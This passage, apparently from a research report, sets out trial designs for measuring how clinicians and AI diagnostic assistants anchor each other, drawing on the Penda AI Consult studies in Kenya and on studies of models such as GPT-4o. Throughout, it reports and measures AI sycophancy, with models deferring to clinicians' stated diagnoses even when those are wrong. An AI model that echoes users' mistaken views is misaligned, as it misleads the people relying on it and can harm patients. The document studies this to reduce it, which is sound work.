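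### Assigning agreement at random

The three-group trial measures the effect of the outputs a particular model happens to produce. To measure how agreement affects an expert, whichever model it comes from, a researcher can have a computer record the expert's first answer and then randomly show her an output that agrees with it, an output that disagrees, or nothing.

The group that sees no output is essential. Imagine that physicians with a wrong first answer keep it 90% of the time after seeing no output, 96% after agreement and 55% after a correct alternative. Agreement has then raised the rate at which they keep their errors by six points, and disagreement has lowered it by 35. Without the no-output group, the researcher would see only the 41-point difference between the other two groups and couldn't separate the two effects. The experiments on ear infections, skin cancer and tumour cells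 had no such group.

The trial also needs experts who start out right and experts who start out wrong. One experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* randomly gave people a reply that either affirmed what they had done or didn't, but used only scenarios in which most human judges thought the person was in the wrong. The agreeing reply was always the worse advice, so we can't tell whether people responded to agreement or to the content of the reply. When an expert starts out wrong, the disagreeing output should sometimes offer the correct diagnosis and sometimes a different wrong one, to separate the effect of being contradicted from that of hearing the correct answer.

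Researchers may not need to write these outputs by hand. A model often gives different answers to the same case, so a researcher can run it many times without showing it the expert's view, then keep some outputs that agree with that view and some that don't. Both kinds are real blind outputs in the model's normal style. If the model always gives the same answer, the researcher has to instruct it to argue for another diagnosis, and that argument may be less convincing than one the model would make unprompted.

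Batista and Griffiths used something close to this design in their number puzzle, randomly choosing whether the next sequence fitted or contradicted a participant's guess. Nobody appears to have used the design with experts and a language model.

### Long conversations

So far the expert has seen one output. In a real consultation she may reply, get a new answer and reply again, with each message shaped by the ones before it. The simplest way to study such an exchange is to assign each person to one kind of AI for the whole conversation. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* did this for eight rounds. In one study in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, participants discussed opinions with an assigned AI for up to seven turns. These experiments can measure the total effect of a conversation, but they can't show whether it came from the first reply or built up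 gradually.

A researcher can randomise at each turn. Before every reply, a computer randomly chooses whether the model reads the whole conversation or a version without the physician's opinions. The physician then states her probability of a clot after each reply. The researcher can compare her estimates after the two kinds of reply, and check whether the third supportive reply shifts her estimate as much as the first.

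Removing her opinions is difficult because her questions can imply them. "What dose of diuretic should I start?" contains no diagnosis, but it shows that she has settled on heart failure. The model's earlier replies may also reflect her view, so the researcher has to edit it out or regenerate the replies without it. A practical compromise is to give the model only the facts she has added, such as a new test result. This measures the effect of everything else in the conversation, including her questions, so it is less informative about the effect of her stated diagnosis.

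Eight turns with two options each produce 256 possible sequences, which is far too many to compare, so the researcher can estimate the average effect of a blind reply at each turn but not the effect of a particular sequence. If an early blind reply makes some physicians abandon a diagnosis of heart failure, those who still hold it at turn five are unusually stubborn, and comparing only them would mislead. A fair comparison at turn five groups physicians only by the reply randomly chosen for them at that turn.

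In a live system, physicians decide whether to tell the assistant what they suspect. Those who do may be more confident or have easier cases, so comparing them with those who don't would confuse the effect of sharing with the reasons for it. Imai and colleagues discuss designs in which researchers randomly encourage a behaviour that they can't impose. For example, the assistant could ask a random half of physicians for their working diagnosis before it replies. The result would apply only to physicians who share their view when asked but wouldn't share it unprompted.

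### Differences in tone

An exposed output may call the physician's suspicion "well founded", or sound warmer and more certain. Her final answer could then change because of the tone rather than a different list of diagnoses. The tone might also reveal which group she is in.

A hospital deciding whether to hide physicians' opinions from its assistant needs to measure the whole effect, including the part due to tone. But a researcher who wants to know why the loop occurs has to separate the effect of tone from the rest. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) shows that this can be done. In the experiment, 304 people judged whether statements were true, then judged them again after seeing an AI's answer. The researchers varied how detailed the answer was and how confident it sounded, and both could affect how far people's beliefs moved.

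A three-group trial could do the same by crossing the content of the blind and exposed outputs with a neutral and an agreeable tone. A simpler option is to show both outputs as ranked lists with reasons and next steps, and delete any reference to the physician. If a second model rewrites the outputs, the researcher has to check that it hasn't changed the diagnoses. The researcher also needs to consider length. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* left out questions for which the model had cited more than five passages, to limit how much physicians had to read.

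At the end, experts should guess which output they saw. If they guess correctly much more often than chance, the blinding has failed.

Conlon and Schwardmann found no evidence that flattery made people more willing to accept critical information. But their more sycophantic chatbot differed from the other in both tone and arguments, so they could look for an effect of tone only in differences between conversations that the experiment didn't control.

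### Outputs that vary from run to run

A study that generates one blind output and one exposed output for each case, and shows them to everyone, can get the direction of the effect wrong. In the earlier example, the model left out the clot in 20% of blind runs and included it in 45% of exposed runs, so there is a 9% chance (0.20 × 0.45) that a single pair would have the clot on the exposed list only. A trial of this one case could then find that sharing a physician's view with the model made her more likely to order the scan, and recruiting more physicians would not correct the mistake.

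The solution is to generate new outputs for each expert, which also matches practice. Everett and colleagues noticed that their AI gave different assessments to different participants for the same vignette. The researcher should show each expert the first run rather than the best, since choosing between runs would introduce the researcher's own judgment. Extra runs not shown to any expert can be used to estimate how much of the difference between the blind and exposed outputs is due to chance.

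### Why the two effects cannot simply be multiplied

Estimating the loop from existing studies would take much less work. A researcher could multiply the expert's effect on the AI, measured in paired runs, by the AI's effect on experts, measured in a trial with planted errors. With the invented numbers from the start of the section, the estimate is 0.35 × 0.40, or 14 percentage points.

Imai and colleagues call this the causal chain approach and explain that it generally fails because the two averages may come from different cases. In the table below, half the cases are ambiguous and half are clear. All three versions have the same averages of 35 and 40 points, but the loop differs in each.

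| | Drop in lists naming a clot: ambiguous, clear | Effect of the list on scans: ambiguous, clear | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both effects equal everywhere | 35, 35 | 40, 40 | 14 points |
| Both effects only in ambiguous cases | 70, 0 | 80, 0 | 28 points |
| Effects in different cases | 70, 0 | 0, 80 | 0 points |

In the second version, the loop in ambiguous cases is 0.70 × 0.80, or 56 points, which averages 28 points over all cases. This pattern is perhaps the most plausible, because an unclear chart makes both the model and the physician easier to sway. If so, multiplying averages would make the loop look smaller than it is. Differences between people matter in the same way. The loop can even run in the opposite direction from both averages, for instance if the physicians who sway the model most also distrust it when it agrees.

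Multiplying effects within each type of case would help, but the other assumptions would remain. A list from which a researcher deleted the clot must affect physicians in the same way as a list from which the model dropped it after reading their view. The model's list would do more damage if it also contained a new argument for heart failure. Physicians must also respond to a given list in the same way whether or not they have told the model what they think. Imai and colleagues show that, for designs that combine two such experiments, this last condition must hold for every individual and not just on average, and no experiment can test it directly.

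The three-group trial avoids these problems because it involves no multiplication. Each expert sees an output the model really produced for her case, and the researcher compares the final answers.

### The effect of asking for a first answer

Every design that measures mutual anchoring asks experts to write down an answer first. They may not do this in ordinary work, and committing to an answer may itself change how they respond to the assistant. A lighter question may have less effect. Conlon and Schwardmann asked only which of two directions participants were leaning, and among people who had no chat, the answer still reliably predicted the final choice in 29 of 30 tasks. But an assistant shown only that one-word answer produces output that poorly approximates what it would produce from a physician's full notes.

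A better check is to add a group of experts who see a blind output without first recording an answer. If their final answers match those of experts who recorded an answer before seeing a blind output, the recording probably made little difference on average.

Another group can answer once, without AI and without expecting any. Comparing its answers with everyone else's first answers would show whether experts make less effort when they know they can revise. Neither of these groups can see an exposed output, because the model never receives their opinions. The trial therefore measures the loop only for experts who commit to an answer before they see the assistant's. If the extra groups show that committing changes how experts respond, a hospital should apply the result only where its physicians also commit first.

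## A worked trial with numbers

Suppose a hospital uses written cases to run the three-group trial (no output, blind output or exposed output) on an AI assistant it may buy. All figures for this trial are invented. The physicians' first answers are wrong in 40% of cases.

### Cases that begin wrong

When a physician starts with a wrong answer, the blind output agrees with it 15% of the time, because the same chart sometimes misleads both her and the model. The exposed output agrees with it 45% of the time. Physicians keep a wrong answer 90% of the time if they see no output, 95% if they see an output that agrees, and 50% if they see one that disagrees. The share of wrong answers they keep is therefore

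(0.15 × 0.95) + (0.85 × 0.50) = 0.5675 after blind output

(0.45 × 0.95) + (0.55 × 0.50) = 0.7025 after exposed output

The loop is the difference between 70.25% and 56.75%, or 13.5 percentage points.

In this example, multiplying the two separate effects gives the same answer. Showing the model the physician's view makes it 30 percentage points more likely to agree with her mistake. Its agreement makes her 45 points more likely to keep the mistake (95% against 50%), so the combined effect is 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.135. Multiplying works here only because the invented physicians respond to agreement and disagreement in the same way in every case, whichever output they see.

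Suppose instead that the model disagrees more gently after reading a physician's answer, calling heart failure a reasonable suspicion before it suggests a clot. When it disagrees this way, physicians keep their wrong answer 60% of the time instead of 50%. The overall share who keep it after seeing exposed output becomes (0.45 × 0.95) + (0.55 × 0.60) = 0.7575, and the loop measured in the trial grows to 19 points. Multiplying the original 30 and 45 points would still give 13.5.

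With the original figures, most of the loop comes from lost corrections. An output that disagrees lowers the rate at which physicians keep their errors by 40 points compared with no output, and one that agrees raises it by 5. Exposure changes 30 in every 100 outputs from disagreement to agreement, so lost corrections account for 12 of the loop's 13.5 points (0.30 × 40) and added reassurance for the other 1.5 (0.30 × 5). A real three-group trial could not separate these two parts, because it would not assign agreement at random.

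Counting false confirmations would exaggerate the harm. Physicians start out wrong in 400 of 1,000 cases. The AI agrees with the error and the physician keeps it in 57 of those cases after blind output and 171 after exposed output. Exposed output therefore adds 114 false confirmations, but it raises the total number of surviving errors by only 54, from 227 to 281, because physicians would have kept many of those errors even if the AI had disagreed.

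### Cases that begin right

In the other 60% of cases, the physician's first answer is right. The blind output is wrong in 10% of these and the exposed output in 4%, because reading a correct answer sometimes saves the model from a mistake. Physicians abandon a right answer 25% of the time after a wrong output and 1% of the time after a right one. They therefore lose

(0.10 × 0.25) + (0.90 × 0.01) = 0.034 of their right answers after blind output

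(0.04 × 0.25) + (0.96 × 0.01) = 0.0196 after exposed output

Here the loop helps, though only by about 1.4 points.

We calculate final accuracy by assuming that everyone who changes a wrong answer switches to the right one, and that nobody working without AI changes a right answer. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases in each group.

| | No output | Blind output | Exposed output |
|---|---|---|---|
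| Began wrong, ended right | 40 | 173 | 119 |
| Began right, ended right | 600 | 580 | 588 |
| Right at the end | 640 | 753 | 707 |

Final accuracy is about 64% with no AI, 75.3% with blind output and 70.7% with exposed output. The assistant helps in both forms, but the loop cuts the benefit by about 40%, from 11.3 points to 6.7. A hospital that compared only the exposed output with no AI would find that the product is useful but not that the same model could help more.

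Whether the loop helps or hurts overall depends on how often physicians start out wrong. It lowers the final result by 13.5 points when the physician starts out wrong and raises it by 1.4 points when the physician starts out right, so it would break even if physicians started out wrong in just under 10% of cases. If they were wrong less often than that, a model that leaned towards their answers would slightly improve the final result.

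Assuming that everyone who leaves a wrong answer finds the right one favors the AI. If a fifth of them moved to a different wrong answer, final accuracy would be 63.2% with no AI, 71.8% with blind output and 68.3% with exposed output. The loop would then lower accuracy by 3.5 points instead of 4.5.

### How many physicians to recruit

The main comparison is between 56.75% and 70.25%, the shares of wrong answers that survive the blind and exposed outputs. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists, and want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. That chance is the trial's power. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a formula for the number of observations each group needs:

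n = [1.960 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, and p̄ is their average, 0.635. The values 1.960 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. The top of the fraction reflects how much the answers vary by chance, and comes to about 3.62. The bottom is the square of the expected difference, 0.135², or about 0.0182. Dividing the two gives 199, the number of cases that begin wrong needed in each group.

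This formula treats every answer as independent, but a stubborn physician will tend to keep several of her errors, so her second and third answers add less information than answers from new people would. Suppose each physician judges eight cases and begins wrong in 3.2 of them on average, and the correlation between her answers in those cases is 0.1. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the usual correction, which multiplies the sample by

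1 + (3.2 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.22

That raises the requirement for each group to about 242 cases that begin wrong. At 3.2 such cases per physician, each group needs about 76 physicians.

Even 76 physicians per group is slightly too few, because the correction assumes that every physician contributes the same number of wrong first answers. By chance, some will give one wrong first answer and others five. Rutterford and colleagues recommend a further adjustment when the standard deviation of these numbers is more than 23% of their average, and here it would be about 43%. Their adjusted formula gives a multiplier of 1.28, which means about 254 cases and 80 physicians per group. The trial then needs 240 physicians, or 267 if a tenth drop out.

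The correlation of 0.1 is a guess. If it were 0.05, 71 physicians per group would be enough, and if it were 0.2, the trial would need 97. The size of the loop matters much more, since detecting a loop half as large would take about 330 physicians per group. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, recommend planning for the smallest difference that would matter in practice. They also warn against relying on published effects, which tend to be too large because small studies reach statistical significance mostly when they overestimate the effect.

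Giving each physician more cases reduces the number of physicians needed, but with diminishing returns. With 20 cases each, the trial would need 44 physicians per group. With a correlation of 0.1, it would need at least 20 per group, however many cases they judged. Time also limits the number of cases, since eight would take about an hour and a half at the pace of the AI-second physicians in Everett's trial.

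The physicians' first answers might also be wrong less often than expected. If only 25% were wrong, 80 physicians would supply 160 wrong first answers instead of the roughly 254 the trial needs. The researcher can guard against this by planning to recruit until there are enough wrong first answers. Counting them doesn't reveal how the groups' final answers compare.

Comparing final accuracy across all cases would be simpler but would require more physicians, because the difference is only 4.5 points. Detecting it would take about 1,500 cases per group before correcting for clustering, and about 320 physicians per group after. Adjusting for whether each first answer was right would cut the number of physicians by nearly half, to about twice what the main comparison needs.

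A trial with 80 physicians per group would be too small to measure reliably how much the loop protects right answers. In each group, physicians would start with the right answer in about 384 cases. They would abandon it in about 13 of those cases after blind output and in seven or eight after exposed output. Chance could easily hide or reverse a difference that small, so a statistically insignificant result would not rule out a protective effect.

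### How published trials compare

With 240 physicians judging eight cases each, the invented trial would collect 1,920 pairs of first and final answers. Everett's trial had 70 physicians and 254 cases, and the planted-error trial by Qazi and colleagues had 44 physicians and 264 cases. A newer planted-error trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, had 72 physicians with six vignettes each.

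Those trials addressed other questions, so they did not need to detect a loop. But if a researcher used Qazi's numbers to compare blind and exposed outputs, and 40% of cases began wrong, the trial would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a 13.5-point loop.

Some of these trials also set their sample size without allowing for several answers from the same person. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Tool to Teammate*, the preprint of their trial, that they calculated power by case, not by participant. Qazi's entry in the AEA RCT Registry lists "No clustering". That is accurate for the randomisation, which assigned individual doctors, but each doctor judged six cases and the planned analysis compared the groups case by case. If the researcher in the invented trial had ignored clustering, she would have recruited about 63 physicians per group instead of 80,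 and her real power would have been about 70%.

A large total can also hide how few cases bear on the question. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* covered 260 consultations by 13 physicians, but the AI's main suggestion was wrong in only 98. The 95% interval for the effect of seeing a wrong suggestion ran from a 2.7-point fall to a 36.8-point rise in how often physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis.

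### What to decide before the trial starts

The analysis plan should name one main comparison, here between the exposed-output and blind-output groups in cases where the first answer was wrong. The outcome should be whether the final diagnosis is wrong, not whether the physician kept her first answer, because replacing one mistake with another does not help the patient. If the researcher treated all three comparisons between groups as equally important, she would need a stricter threshold for each. Dividing the 5% false-positive risk by three would mean she needed about 106 physicians per group instead of 80.

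The plan should also state how graders will decide whether a diagnosis is right, and it should count every physician in her assigned group even if she ignored the output. The researcher could use the same kind of regression as the copilot study, which allows for differences between physicians and between cases. The regression should also let the size of the loop vary by case, since a single case produced nearly all of the harm from real clinicians' lists in the GPT-4o test by Lopez and colleagues.

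No simple formula covers all of this. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* recommends basing the sample size on the planned analysis, and suggests simulation for some situations where the standard corrections are unreliable. The researcher would simulate thousands of trials using her assumed rates, analyse each as planned, and count how often she detected the loop.

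She will probably find a clear effect in cases that began wrong and an unclear one in cases that began right. That alone would not show that the loop works differently in the two kinds of case. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, recommends testing the difference between the two effects directly.

#### When to record the first answer

Dividing the cases by whether the physician's first answer was right is safe only if she recorded that answer before the computer assigned her to a group. Hirji and Fagerland (2009), in *Outcome based subgroup analysis*, call a subgroup "proper" if it is defined by characteristics from before the trial treatment and "improper" if it is defined by anything measured after randomisation. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021) say in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* that researchers often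 get this wrong.

Suppose an AI's output has no effect on anyone. Physicians who know they will get no output first answer 400 of 1,000 cases wrong and leave 360 of those errors uncorrected, or 90%. Physicians who know that AI help is coming rush their first answers and get another 100 easy cases wrong, then correct all 100 when they look again. They leave 360 of 500 errors uncorrected, or 72%. The AI appears to have lowered the share of errors that go uncorrected by 18 percentage points, even though both groups finish with 640 right answers.

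Keeping the assignment secret until the physician gives her first answer prevents it from affecting that answer in a single case, but not across eight cases. After seeing the AI contradict her in three cases, she may take more care over her first answer to the fourth. If she does, and she stays in the same group throughout, her assignment has influenced which of her later first answers are wrong.

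One solution is to collect all eight first answers before assigning her to a group, then have her go back through the cases. She will need time to reread them, and so will the physicians who see no output. The other solution is to assign each case separately, after she has answered it. Each physician would then contribute to all three groups, so differences between physicians would largely cancel out, and about 187 physicians in total might be enough. But she would see a mix of blind and exposed outputs, and might trust the exposed ones less than she would if the assistant had agreed with her all along.

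## Studying the two directions in clinical practice

Many physicians now use AI while treating patients, but headline figures overstate how many. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 39% of US physicians said they used it for summaries of medical research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024. This is the survey category closest to asking a language model a clinical question. Only 17% used AI to assist diagnosis, which may include systems that read images. The survey's 81% figure for "awareness or use" includes 9% who weren't sure which AI tools their practice offered.

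Researchers have less control over real consultations than over vignettes, because clinicians decide when to consult the model and what to tell it. When Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, first offered its staff a tool called AI Consult, clinicians pressed a button for advice and picked one of four prompts (*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*). Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* that clinicians used the tool in 46.8% of consultations. The patients in those consultations may have been harder to diagnose than the rest, or the clinicians may just have had more time.

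The correct answer may also become known late or never, because a patient can recover from an infection that nobody identified, or go to another hospital. Patients' behaviour is a poor substitute for a confirmed diagnosis. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) found that patients at Penda were less likely to seek care elsewhere if reviewers thought their medicine was inappropriate (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

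### AI Consult in Kenya

Korom's team, from Penda and OpenAI, studied a second version of AI Consult in early 2025. Its users were clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a one-year internship. Clinicians no longer had to ask for advice, because GPT-4o checked the record whenever they finished a part of it, such as the history, the diagnosis or the prescription. A green light meant no concern, and a yellow light meant optional advice. A red light opened a warning that clinicians had to acknowledge but could overrule.

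The researchers randomly gave about half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits to 57 clinicians with access and 49 without. Physicians who didn't know about the tool then rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, clinicians with access made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors.

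These ratings depend on the clinicians' notes, which were longer with AI Consult, so some of the improvement may be in the notes and not in the care. Pairs of reviewers also agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained a diagnostic error (0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of patient outcomes, which enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinician and clinic, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could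 easily have missed a modest benefit. Reviewers again preferred the notes of clinicians with the tool.

A study in Nigeria suggests why reviewing notes and examining patients can lead to different judgments of the same care plan. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), 21 health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and revised it after advice from a model. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both plans without being told which was which. The physicians found errors in 64% of first drafts and about 63% of revised plans. For 59 selected patients, academic physicians also rated the plans using only the records, including the on-site physician's notes and the test results. They found errors 16 percentage points less often in the revised plans than in the first drafts, while the on-site physicians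 saw no reliable difference for those patients. The academic physicians may have been better judges, but they had never met the patients.

### Which direction these studies measured

Both studies measured AI-to-expert influence. Penda also ran AI Consult in shadow mode for the clinicians without access, hiding its output from them, so the researchers could compare the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert in each group. Both groups started at 35–40%. By the end, the share was 20% for clinicians who could see the alerts and 40% for those who could not. The visible alerts evidently changed what clinicians recorded, but the same AI was used to raise the alerts and to assess whether clinicians had resolved them, so this isn't independent evidence of better care.

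The Nigerian study recorded each health worker's plan before and after the advice, so it can show which suggestions the workers accepted. Its figures imply that they followed 37% of the suggestions that would have brought their plans closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would have moved them further away. If the physician's plan is a fair standard, the workers could hardly tell good advice from bad. The study had no group that revised its plans without AI.

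Neither study measured how much clinicians influenced the AI's answers. In shadow mode, the clinician couldn't see the model's answer, but the model's input included her notes, which contained her diagnosis, so its output wasn't blind to her judgment.

The missing measurement could matter a lot, because GPT-4o accepted nearly every clinician's argument in the tests by Lopez and colleagues. But Penda had instructed it to look for errors, which may have made it less likely to agree with clinicians. Reviewers found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the final light for the diagnosis was green. The model may have deferred to those diagnoses or missed the errors independently.

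### Running the model silently

A hospital can measure the clinician's effect on the AI without changing what anyone sees:

1. When the clinician receives advice, save the record exactly as the model read it, along with the advice.
2. Copy the record and remove her impression, including her diagnosis, her planned treatment and phrases such as "probably cardiac".
3. Run the same version of the model on both copies several times, and store the outputs without showing them to her.
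4. Compare how often her diagnosis and next steps appear in each set of outputs, and check the advice she actually saw against both.

This design applies the paired run to live patients. If the two outputs differ in substance for only 150 of 1,000 patients, the hospital can focus its follow-up on those 150 to find out which output was better.

To learn how the blind output would have changed her decisions, the hospital still needs a three-group trial.

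Hidden output also creates an ethical problem. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after visiting a Penda clinician who had no access to AI Consult. Running in shadow mode, the tool had raised several red alerts recommending closer examination of the heart and lungs. Researchers should decide in advance which hidden warnings will go to a person who can act on them, and count those visits separately.

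### When the impression has shaped the record

Deleting "heart failure" from a chart doesn't remove the suspected diagnosis's influence on the rest of the record. A physician who suspects heart failure may ask about swollen ankles but not about a recent long flight, and order a heart scan but not a test for clots. The model then receives a record full of evidence about the heart. If its blind output also ranks heart failure first, the comparison will show no influence, even though her suspicion determined what evidence the model was given.

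The silent run therefore measures only the effect of her stated impression and will usually understate her full influence. The researcher could use a copy of the record from before she saw the patient, but it contains much less information and may include a triage nurse's suspicion. Marking unasked questions as "not asked" would at least discourage the model from assuming that an unrecorded symptom is absent.

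A better solution is to have a second clinician examine the patient independently. Abaluck and colleagues came close to this when they reran their model with the physician's history and examination findings instead of the health worker's, but kept the health worker's diagnosis and plan. The model's suggestions about laboratory tests moved closer to the physician's choices, but its suggestions about prescriptions hardly changed. It still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's.

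That experiment changed the evidence and kept the impression, whereas a silent run does the reverse. A researcher could do both by running the model on each examiner's findings, with and without the first clinician's diagnosis. A second examination is expensive, so a hospital might arrange one only for a random sample of patients. The second examiner will also form her own impressions, but they won't come from the first clinician.

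### Carry-over between cases

What a clinician learns from the AI about one patient can affect how she treats the next, even if she gets no advice the second time. At Penda, the share of visits in which the tool rated at least one part of the record red on first check fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, and stayed between 45% and 50% among those who could not. Korom and colleagues interpret the drop as learning, although some clinicians may only have learned what to write to avoid an alert. Either way, after weeks with the tool, a clinician's first answer is no longer what she would have written if she had never used it.

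Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model this problem for judges who see an algorithm's risk score for some defendants. Most trials assume that showing the score in one case doesn't affect decisions in another. In one version of their model, a judge follows the algorithm more readily the more often she has seen it. When she and the algorithm disagree, her chance of following it is

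b + a × (share of earlier cases with advice)

where b is her starting willingness to follow it and a is how much exposure adds.

To apply this to physicians, suppose that following the AI every time would raise the scan rate by 30 percentage points, and that b is 0.2 and a is 0.4. If a trial shows each physician advice in a random half of her cases, she follows it 40% of the time (0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5), and the measured effect is 12 points. If she gets advice in every case, she follows it 60% of the time, and the effect is 18 points. Randomising by case would therefore understate the effect of full adoption by a third.

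The trial can also overstate the effect. If frequent alerts wear physicians out, those who get advice in only half their cases will respond to it more than they would in ordinary use. Raji and Liu tested these ideas in simulations based on a real experiment with one judge. The simulations show how large the error could be under assumed behaviour but don't measure it among clinicians. Raji and Liu also point out that checking whether the order of cases mattered won't reliably detect the problem, because reordering leaves the judge's average exposure unchanged.

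### Randomising by case, clinician or clinic

| Randomise by | Protects against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Differences between clinicians and between clinics | What a clinician learns in one condition affects her cases in the other |
| Clinician | Carry-over between conditions within one person | Colleagues share habits and patients, and the trial needs more cases |
| Clinic | Sharing among colleagues at the same clinic | There are few clinics, and they differ in staff and patients |

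Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinicians in the Penda trial because one person could not realistically alternate between working with and without the tool. The groups still overlapped. The researchers excluded 306 patients who had seen clinicians from both groups, and a software error briefly gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to the tool. Clinicians with the tool could also pass on what they had learned to those without it. In the earlier study, one clinician reported that better notes had "a ripple effect on non users of AI". Such sharing makes the groups more alike and hides part of the tool's effect.

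The share of patients in each group also varied widely between clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients in the analysis saw a clinician with AI Consult and 24 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. This may be why the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool but the adjusted odds were lower. Assigning half the clinicians in each clinic to the tool, as Korom and colleagues did, reduces this problem.

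Randomising whole clinics would prevent most sharing, but 16 clinics are too few. The trial's planners assumed about 90 patients per clinician and increased the sample by half to allow for clustering, which implies a correlation of about 0.006 between patients of the same clinician. If patients at the same clinic were as strongly correlated, 16 clinics could never provide as much information as 3,000 independent patients, however many they treated, and the planners needed the equivalent of about 5,400. The correlation is probably weaker within a clinic than within one clinician's caseload, but a clinic-level trial would still need a larger network.

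Randomising clinicians within each clinic seems the best compromise for a first study of the loop. A researcher who also wants to study carry-over can vary how often each clinician sees blind output, for instance in none, half or all of her cases. The researcher can then test whether seeing a mixture changes how clinicians respond to exposed output, by comparing those who see a mixture with those who see only exposed output. Raji and Liu note that economists use similar designs to study effects that spread from one person to another.

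### What conversation logs can support

Most hospitals will have logs long before they run a trial. Logs can show how often clinicians state a diagnosis before asking for advice, how often the model agrees, and whether the clinicians ask for alternatives. They don't show what a clinician would have done without the model, or even whether she read its answer. Penda's managers recognised that a clinician might leave a red alert unresolved because she hadn't seen it, hadn't read it or had decided to reject it. After an infant died early in the study, investigators couldn't establish whether the clinician had seen the alerts recommending oxygen.

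A clinician's own account can't settle the matter either. Michigan Public (2026) describes how Njeri, a clinical officer, heard a whoosh in an infant's chest that led to the diagnosis of a heart defect. She credits AI Consult and says she would have missed it "on any other day". She may well be right, but neither her memory nor the log can show what would have happened without the tool.

Logs are more useful if the hospital also saves the notes from before and after the advice. In their safety review of the first version of AI Consult, Agweyu and colleagues had physicians examine 1,469 sets of such records. In 62% of them, clinicians made no changes in response to the advice. The model gave potentially harmful advice in 115, and the final notes fully or partly reflected that advice in 67 of these. Clinicians therefore seem to accept bad advice often, though in some of these cases the advice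 may have supported a harmful item the clinician had already written. To tell which happened, researchers have to check each item against the first notes. Without a comparison group, they also can't tell which changes the clinician would have made anyway.

Logs are best suited to measuring the expert's influence on the AI, because researchers can later rerun the model on the saved text with the clinician's stated impression removed. They need the complete input, including hidden instructions and any earlier messages. Once the developer withdraws the model version the clinicians used, researchers can no longer collect that version's output without the clinician's impression, so a hospital that may want this comparison should store silent runs from the start.

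## Ways to reduce anchoring in each direction, and what they cost

A remedy that works in one direction may do nothing in the other. If a hospital hides a physician's suspicion from its AI assistant, the assistant can't repeat it to her, but she may still accept a mistake the assistant makes on its own. So evidence that a remedy protects the model's answers doesn't show that it improves physicians' decisions.

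### Keeping the expert's view from steering the model

The simplest remedy is to get the model's answer before telling it what the physician thinks. The studies by Everett and by Lopez showed that asking the model to ignore her view is not enough, so the system has to run the model without that view. Lopez and colleagues recommend this "model-first" order for models that accept almost any argument, and suggest treating those that are harder to sway as a separate second opinion. The physician's opinion can't influence an answer the model has already given, though the chart may still reflect her suspicion.

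A physician who withholds her opinion to avoid anchoring the model may also leave out evidence that only she has. Suppose a patient has either heart failure or a clot, and the chart suggests heart failure is four times as likely, so the chance of a clot is 20%. At the bedside, the physician notices that one calf is swollen and tender, which we'll assume is ten times as common with a clot as with heart failure. This raises the chance of a clot to about 71%, but a model given only the chart will still estimate 20%.

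She can avoid most of this loss by typing in the finding without the diagnosis. Some knowledge is harder to separate from opinion. If she thinks a patient looks sicker than his test results suggest but can't say why, she can only give the model that information by telling it her opinion.

#### Stating uncertainty

A physician who does share her view can say that she is unsure of it. Lopez and colleagues put a statement beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning" before the clinician's list. They also tried telling the model in its instructions that the user was an inexperienced clinician prone to errors, and tried combining the two. They tested all three versions on GPT-5 with its reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

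Without these changes, the misleading input lowered the share of lists with the correct diagnosis by 10.4 percentage points for GPT-5, 3.2 for Claude and 2.9 for Gemini. All three versions eliminated this drop for GPT-5 and Gemini. With stated uncertainty, Claude's share rose from 67.3% to 73.0%, slightly above the 70.5% it reached without clinician input. Correct lists from clinicians helped the models about as much with the same statement of doubt before them as without it.

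Diagnosis rankings improved less. Claude ranked the correct diagnosis first in 43.0% of runs with stated uncertainty, up from 35.9% but still below its rate without the clinician. GPT-5 and Gemini improved little or not at all.

The models also repeated fewer of the clinician's harmful next steps. The table's figures are averages across the three models, and the "after" figures are apparently averages across the three versions as well.

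| Possible harm | Repeated in any of 20 runs, before | After | Repeated in more than half the runs, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
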